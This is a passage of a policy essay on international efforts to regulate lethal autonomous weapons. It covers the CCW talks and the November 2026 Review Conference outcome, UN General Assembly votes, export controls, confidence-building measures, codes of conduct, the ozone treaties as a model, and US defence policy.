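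In November 2023 the experts received a firmer mandate. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) quotes it as being to formulate by consensus "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The experts could therefore draft the contents of an agreement while leaving open whether the result would be one. From 2024 the Dutch chair produced successive versions of a "rolling text". The May 2025 version described a lethal autonomous weapon, in essence, as one that can select and engage a target without human intervention. It would prohibit weapons that nobody could use lawfully and limit the types of target and the duration, area and scale of an operation. These limits draw much more on the rules on attacks than on the rule on wounds. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the text, and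 Automated Decision Research counted more than 70 a year later.

Meanwhile, supporters of a treaty took the subject to the UN General Assembly, where resolutions can pass by majority vote but are not binding. The Assembly voted 152 to 4 with 11 abstentions in December 2023, 166 to 3 with 15 abstentions in December 2024, and 164 to 6 with 7 abstentions in December 2025. The United States voted in favour in 2024 and against in 2025. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports 163 votes in favour in October 2026, probably in the Assembly's disarmament committee, since the full Assembly normally votes in December.

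The expert group finished in September 2026. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining the weapons. Human Rights Watch, which supports a treaty, says in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the final report understates the group's progress but is a sufficient foundation for negotiations.

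The decision fell to the Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations. On the first day, Russia held up the conference in a dispute over the rights of observers, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Support for a treaty was still broad, and halfway through the week Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* reported 98 states in favour.

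The most detailed account of the closing hours is Løvold's (2026) *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, published by the advocacy group Lex International. Løvold clearly wants a treaty, and part of the account relies on what delegates said privately, but it is specific about the drafts. The original proposal was to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, its main parts were in square brackets, which mark disputed text. On Friday a "framework protocol" appeared, which puzzled delegates because the CCW is already a framework. Overnight the majority gave up the word "protocol" and offered to negotiate "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", without settling whether it would be binding. Russia reportedly rejected that too. By 3:30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the text no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

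States agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, who called this a "significant achievement" but conceded that the glass might be half empty. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026) cites the conference chair, who described the deal as an agreement to start drafting.

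The chair's description has some merit, since an "instrument" is more definite than the "set of elements" in the previous mandate. The verb is less encouraging, because the expert group already had to elaborate "possible measures" by consensus under its mandate before November 2023.

### Speed or opposition

Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, gave an explanation for the delay that is consistent with the joint article's argument. ABC News quotes him as saying, "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy." Activists blamed Russia and the United States, and CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) likewise attributes the weak agreement to opposition from big arms producers.

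In 2014 delegates were discussing weapons that mostly did not exist, and by 2026 activists were saying that drones able to strike independently had seen limited use in war. The changing technology was hard to define, and for years the experts had no agreed definition. They agreed on a text in September 2026 but still could not start negotiations in November. On the last night, Russia reportedly refused the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", which would have caused the same dispute even if the technology had not changed.

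The CCW's history is also evidence that treaties are not inherently slow. Protocol IV took nine years from the first Swedish and Swiss initiative, but less than two from the start of formal preparatory talks in 1994. The talks on autonomous weapons have lasted twelve years without reaching negotiations.

Opposition is the better explanation, and it extends beyond Russia. Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* quotes a Russian diplomat who said in May 2023 that many delegations gave priority to human control but that Russia's priorities were "somewhat different". Hiebert also describes a US administration set on dominating autonomous weapons, and says China talks on and off about a ban while its army tries to automate much of warfare. The consensus rule makes it hard to know how many other governments object, because they can keep quiet while Russia objects.

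Speed does matter indirectly, because each year of delay probably strengthens opposition to a ban. As drones prove effective in Ukraine, armies have more to lose from one. Blinding lasers were easier to ban partly because governments acted before anyone had much to give up.

Fifteen years later there is still no treaty, as the group forecast, but this is mainly because powerful states do not want one, rather than for the reason the group gave. O'Meara's remark in Miami about not wanting to fight fair describes that obstacle better than anything in Part VI.

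The complaint that treaties adapt poorly is partly right. The CCW's designers expected new weapons, and its members added Protocol IV on blinding lasers in 1995, rewrote the mine rules in 1996, extended the convention to civil wars in 2001 and adopted a protocol on explosive remnants in 2003, but they have added no protocol since. In 2011 the United States backed a protocol on cluster munitions, and about 50 states opposed it because it was weaker than the ban many of them had already joined. Consensus can therefore block weak rules as well as strong ones. How well a rule ages also depends on its drafting. Protocol IV has needed no amendment in three decades of improving lasers because it refers to blindness, not power or wavelength. A rule requiring human control over the choice of target might last equally well, though states would have to agree on what control means.

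Løvold concludes that governments serious about a treaty must now look outside the CCW. They could hold a separate conference, as they did for mines, or use the General Assembly, where states negotiated the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. Either way, Russia and the United States would lose their veto over the text, but they could also stay out of the treaty, as every state with nuclear weapons has done with the 2017 ban.

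## Export controls, confidence-building measures and other non-binding arrangements

Governments that can't agree on a treaty can still adopt soft law, meaning principles or norms that guide conduct but, unlike treaties and other hard law, aren't legally enforceable. In Part VI of the joint article, Marchant and colleagues judged that oversight of LARs would probably lean towards soft law at first, because formal treaties "may not be practicable" in the short term.

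Apart from the slowness of treaty-making, their reasons for favouring soft law were practical. Officials can launch a soft-law arrangement quickly and revise it as the technology changes, and people outside government can help write it. They admitted that such arrangements bind nobody and are often vaguer than treaties. They also thought a code of conduct might offer some protection while governments negotiated a treaty, and might become the starting point for one.

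The philosopher George Lucas, one of the eleven, later put the preference for soft law more strongly. In *Legal and Ethical Precepts Governing Emerging Military Technologies* (2013), he credits the article with recommending soft law over "unenforceable treaties". He also calls proposals to outlaw autonomous weapons premature. The article is less hostile to treaties than he suggests.

O'Meara's own proposals are in the sixth chapter of *Governing Military Technologies in the 21st Century*, "Arms around the Problem", so it would be a mistake to cite Part VI as his preference. The book's opening chapter contains a reason to be wary of self-regulation. O'Meara compares new technology to a genie that grants wishes in a hurry. The shamans who released it are busy with other genies and have given little thought to what anyone should wish for. If engineers are like these shamans, a scheme that depends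 on their foresight has a weak basis.

### The Australia Group and export lists

In the 1980s Iraq made chemical weapons for its war with Iran, partly from materials bought from Western companies. Export rules differed between countries, so a buyer refused in one country could try another. In 1985 Australia brought together mostly Western governments to align their rules. The Australia Group, as it became known, had 41 members when Marchant and colleagues described it. Its members meet every year and keep a shared list of dual-use chemicals, germs and equipment.

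No treaty obliges members to follow the list, but each member writes it into its own export law, so a company that ships a listed item without a licence breaks the law of its own country. Members also tell one another when they refuse a sale and consult before approving a similar one, which makes it harder for a buyer refused by one member to buy from another.

Marchant and colleagues classify the group as "transgovernmental dialogue", their term for regular informal meetings of officials, but do not say what a list for robots would contain. Export controls would suit scarce parts fairly well. A few countries make the most advanced chips and military thermal cameras, and they would not need Russia's consent to refuse sales to particular buyers.

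Shops sell most parts of a small autonomous drone by the million, including the motors, batteries, cameras and small computers, and much of the software is free. The drones Ukraine used to attack Russian bomber bases in June 2025 reportedly ran ArduPilot, an autopilot program that hobbyists helped write. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), from the American defence think tank CNAS, reports the sceptics' argument that AI will be exceptionally hard to control because, unlike landmines or missiles, civilians develop it for general purposes.

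Autonomy is also difficult to define on an export control list. The Missile Technology Control Regime, a similar group founded in 1987, applies its strictest controls to missiles and drones that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. A licensing official can check both figures against a data sheet, but no such figure distinguishes a camera program that follows a cyclist from one that follows a soldier.

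China's draft rules show the limits of export controls. On 16 October 2026 the government proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, some involving models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas but not access to them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It also exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, which is sensible because a licensing office can't recall a file that thousands of people have copied.

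For autonomous weapons, the exemption for public technology is probably the larger gap. A drone can't use a model on a distant server if an enemy has jammed its radio link, so it needs a copy on board, and the draft might control the export of that copy. But programs that recognise vehicles in video are far smaller than leading AI models, and researchers have published many of them.

All members of the Australia Group have joined the treaties against chemical and biological weapons, so they deny others only what they have given up themselves. No comparable group of exporters has given up autonomous weapons. Combs (2026), in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, reports that ten countries, including the United States, Israel, India and the United Arab Emirates, have agreed to work against the unauthorised transfer or misuse of sensitive AI technology.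 Such an arrangement may keep some components from terrorists, but states outside it could reasonably suspect that its members want to protect their lead.

### Sharing information and pausing deployment

A confidence-building measure is a step, such as sharing information or pausing deployment, that reduces mistrust between states. Governments can take such steps alone or by agreement, often early in an effort to calm a conflict. Marchant and colleagues give the example of the Biosafety Clearing-House, a website where states post their legal decisions about biotechnology products and scientific information about the products' risks. They suggest that states could hold an international conference on lethal autonomous robots (LARs), commit to a limited moratorium on deployment, or share technical information about LARs, including how to verify a future agreement.

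Conferences have been easy to adapt to robotic weapons, and governments have held many since 2011. Information sharing can be adapted only in part. An army can publish its procedures for testing and legal review without much risk, but it will not publish how its drones recognise a target, because an enemy could use that to hide from them.

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on how their warships and aircraft should behave near one another, such as by keeping their distance and signalling their intentions. The article doesn't mention this agreement, but it may be a better model than the clearing-house. Rivals could adopt similar rules for robotic boats and aircraft, because each side can see whether the other's machines keep away, whatever software they run. Such rules would make an accidental clash less likely, though they would do little to protect civilians on land.

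Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that the leaders of the two largest military powers agreed in Shenzhen in November 2026 that humans should stay involved in major military decisions. Neither side has explained how this will work. The word "major" could exclude most of what an autonomous drone does, such as destroying a single truck. Still, the agreement gives officials on both sides something to ask each other about, which is roughly the purpose of a first confidence-building measure.

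The moratorium is the most ambitious of the group's suggestions. Christof Heyns, a UN human rights investigator, proposed a broader version in 2013, asking every state to stop testing, producing and using autonomous weapons until there were agreed rules, but the major military powers did not stop. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had set a precedent in 1958, when they paused nuclear testing without a treaty. That pause lasted until the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, and while it held, each side could watch for the other's explosions. A state that paused the deployment of autonomous weapons would have no comparable way to check on its rivals, for the same reasons that a treaty would be hard to verify.

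Governments would also have to decide which weapons a moratorium covered. Navies have deployed Phalanx guns since 1980, so the moratorium would need either an exception for them or a definition that left them out. Drafting either would involve much of the work of writing a treaty.

### Asilomar and the problem of competing codes

Marchant and colleagues call the Asilomar guidelines one of the first codes of conduct for a new technology and possibly the most successful. In 1974 leading biologists, worried about their new ability to join DNA from different species, asked colleagues around the world to pause certain experiments. In February 1975 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and replaced the pause with safety precautions that were stricter for riskier experiments. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned these into guidelines that bound anyone it funded.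 Scientists around the world have widely complied with them.

The funding condition is the part most worth copying, because defence ministries pay for nearly all purpose-built weapons and could write a code into their contracts, as the health institutes did with grants. But the biologists at Asilomar were a small community that published its work and wanted to protect themselves and their neighbours from their own experiments, while weapons engineers work in secret for governments that want an advantage. The guidelines could regulate careless scientists but not a government that wanted a dangerous result. At about the time of the conference, the Soviet Union founded Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that used genetic engineering to make weapons.

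Codes are also easy to write, and the group recognized that this can leave a field with too many of them. In synthetic biology, the US government and two industry bodies had each proposed a voluntary code for managing security risks. None took precedence, so a company could follow the least demanding one. Military AI had a similar excess by 2024, when *International Norms Development and AI in the Military Domain* counted at least seven international initiatives devoted to it.

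Company policies are a newer source of rival codes. Common Dreams' *As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian Protections* reports that the AI company Anthropic lost a $200 million Pentagon contract after refusing to loosen its restrictions on autonomous weapons and surveillance. OpenAI, a competitor, had rewritten its policy against military use to allow national security work. Anthropic's refusal suggests that a company can keep to a voluntary code even when it loses money by doing so, but the military can still buy from another supplier if it dislikes one company's code.

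Marchant and colleagues thought the main benefit of a code might come from writing it, because people have to talk to each other and learn what others will accept. That is plausible, but governments can enjoy this benefit for years without changing any weapons. A more demanding code would set a test, such as the one Lucas proposes, which requires autonomous systems to demonstrably perform at least as well as humans doing similar tasks in similar circumstances. He calls this the "Arkin test" after one of Marchant's co-authors.

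Engineers could apply that test to some tasks, such as telling a tank from a bus, but it would be much harder to apply to proportionality. Anderson, Reisner and Waxman (2014), in *Adapting the Law of Armed Conflict to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, point out that there is no accepted formula for weighing civilian harm against military advantage, and that many military lawyers doubt whether soldiers can truly apply the rule either. Engineers have no human benchmark for a machine if nobody can measure how well soldiers apply the rule.

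### The ozone treaties as a model

Finally, the group suggested a framework convention like the CCW, describing the approach as a hybrid of soft and hard law. Their main example was the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer. In 1985 its parties agreed to cooperate on research and exchange information, but did not commit to cutting any chemical. Two years later the Montreal Protocol required them to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons, the gases in refrigerators and spray cans that damage the ozone layer, by about the end of the century. In 1990 they agreed to end their use altogether.

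Marchant and colleagues argue that the weak beginning is useful because states that distrust one another, or are unsure about the science, can join without much fear. Once they join, they acknowledge that a problem may exist and can set up technical committees to study it. GovAI's *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* likewise calls for standing international frameworks, so that governments can anticipate new technologies instead of reacting to them.

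A technical committee on autonomous weapons would be worth having because it could collect evidence from accidents and compare testing methods even while governments disagreed about a ban. Drafters could also borrow a voting rule from the Montreal Protocol on ozone. Its parties try to reach consensus, but if they fail, a two-thirds majority can speed up the cuts in chemicals the protocol already covers, and the decision binds all parties. A similar rule would let parties to a robotics treaty update a list of banned targets without giving each member a veto.

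The politics would be much harder to copy. A thinner ozone layer harms every country, and a government that gave up chlorofluorocarbons could buy substitutes. The Montreal Protocol also restricted trade with states that stayed out, which gave them a reason to join. An army that gives up autonomous weapons may have no good substitute, and its restraint may benefit a rival that keeps them. A framework lets states act quickly once they are willing, but it doesn't create that willingness. The CCW's framework has not produced a new protocol since 2003.

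### What governments have done since 2023

The US State Department tried soft law on a large scale in February 2023, when it presented a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Under the final version, published that November, governments should review the legality of weapons, train the people who use them, test systems thoroughly and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways, but no weapon is banned. The February draft included a line about human control of nuclear weapons, which the final version does not contain. Nearly 60 states had endorsed the declaration by late 2024, but China and Russia had not.

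The United States launched it at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands hosted with South Korea. The summits invite companies and academics as well as governments, much as the joint article recommended. Each has ended with a non-binding document.

| Summit | Endorsements | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 countries | Endorsed | Endorsed |
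| Seoul, September 2024 | About 60 countries | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| A Coruña, Spain, February 2026 | 35 of the 85 countries attending | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

Russia, which the Dutch did not invite in 2023, endorsed none of them. The summits led to a more formal step in December 2024, when the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/239 on military AI, which the Netherlands and South Korea had proposed. Afina and Paoli (2025), in *The Nuts and Bolts of the Governance of Military Artificial Intelligence*, describe such efforts as "mushrooming" at every level, though the strongest military powers were losing interest at the same time.

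US national policy has taken a similar course. In November 2012 the Defense Department issued Directive 3000.09, which requires autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve certain weapons before development begins and again before troops receive them. *US killer robot policy: Full speed ahead* (2013) argued that the many readers who saw the directive as restraint, including some who thought it imposed a ten-year moratorium, had misread it. That argument has some merit, because the directive sets up an approval process, exempts several kinds of weapon from it, and lets the deputy secretary waive the review in urgent cases. The department updated the directive in January 2023 but kept the same basic standard.

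Since then the Pentagon has emphasized speed. In August 2023 it promised to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command. *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'* (Peniston, 2026) describes it as the military's twelfth combatant command. According to *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026), its stated aim is to fix a purchasing system that can't keep pace with technology. Two months later an internal memo set near-term deadlines for establishing the command (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

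A new command does not repeal the directive, but it gives autonomous weapons a four-star advocate whose pressure the reviewing officials will have to resist. Much also depends on what counts as an autonomous weapon, because that helps decide which systems need senior approval. Tan (2026) writes in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that nobody can agree on what the term means.

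Congress has been a little more cautious. The Center for Security Policy Studies' *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in Warfare* (2026) says that Section 1061 of the defence act for 2026 requires oversight mechanisms before anyone develops weapons that select and attack targets without an operator. This modest provision may outlast stronger language in departmental policy, because the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive but not a statute.

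### Can practice produce rules?

Critics of voluntary norms can cite the US record in the table above. The United States wrote the declaration, helped to promote the summits and then declined to endorse the third summit's document. Binding agreements also fail, but the five governments that withdrew from the Mine Ban Treaty had to announce their decision and wait six months. A government can abandon a political declaration by no longer attending the meetings. Soft law is therefore least dependable when a powerful state changes its mind, which is when it matters most.

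In a 2026 interview with Common Dreams, Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch favoured a binding treaty even if the major powers do not join, arguing that earlier bans on mines and cluster munitions created norms that major powers "eventually abide by". That is partly true of the United States, which restricted its own use of mines for years but later sent both kinds of weapon to Ukraine.

Anderson and colleagues, two American law professors and a former head of the Israeli military's international law department, reject both a ban and a moratorium. They expect states to eventually need some international instrument, perhaps one that requires a way for humans to override each weapon. But they think governments will ignore it unless it mostly records standards they have already come to share while developing real systems. They argue that starting formal negotiations too early locks states into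 rigid positions.

In the meantime, they want each government to publish its general policy, even if it keeps the details secret, and they consider the US directive a step in that direction. Engineers, soldiers and lawyers would work out tests and procedures, which states would compare informally. Their model is the *Tallinn Manual* (2013), in which independent experts set out how existing law applies to cyberwar, but with governments more directly involved.

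Some evidence supports this view. The draft that diplomats were discussing at the UN in May 2025 defined an autonomous weapon in much the same way as the 2012 directive. One country's internal policy seems to have helped supply the language for a possible treaty, although agreeing on a definition does not commit any country to giving up the weapons.

Shared practice reaches fewer states than Anderson and colleagues hope. Persi Paoli and Afina (2025), in *The Tactical Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, observe that states harmonise their internal controls only as far as it gives them a military advantage, for instance within an alliance. NATO members have good reasons to test drones in the same way because their forces fight together, but they have much less reason to share methods with Russia or China, where mistrust is greatest and common standards would help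 most.

Timing is a further difficulty. In the conclusion of their joint article, Marchant and colleagues cite David Collingridge, who argued in 1980 that people know too little about a new technology to regulate it early, and that by the time they know enough, it is too entrenched to change. Anderson and colleagues accept that the chance to shape the rules will probably be brief, but their method requires states to build the weapons while the standards form. Armies will then have budgets, careers and a four-star command invested in them. Standards developed then may well make autonomous weapons safer to use, but they are unlikely to require armies to give them up.
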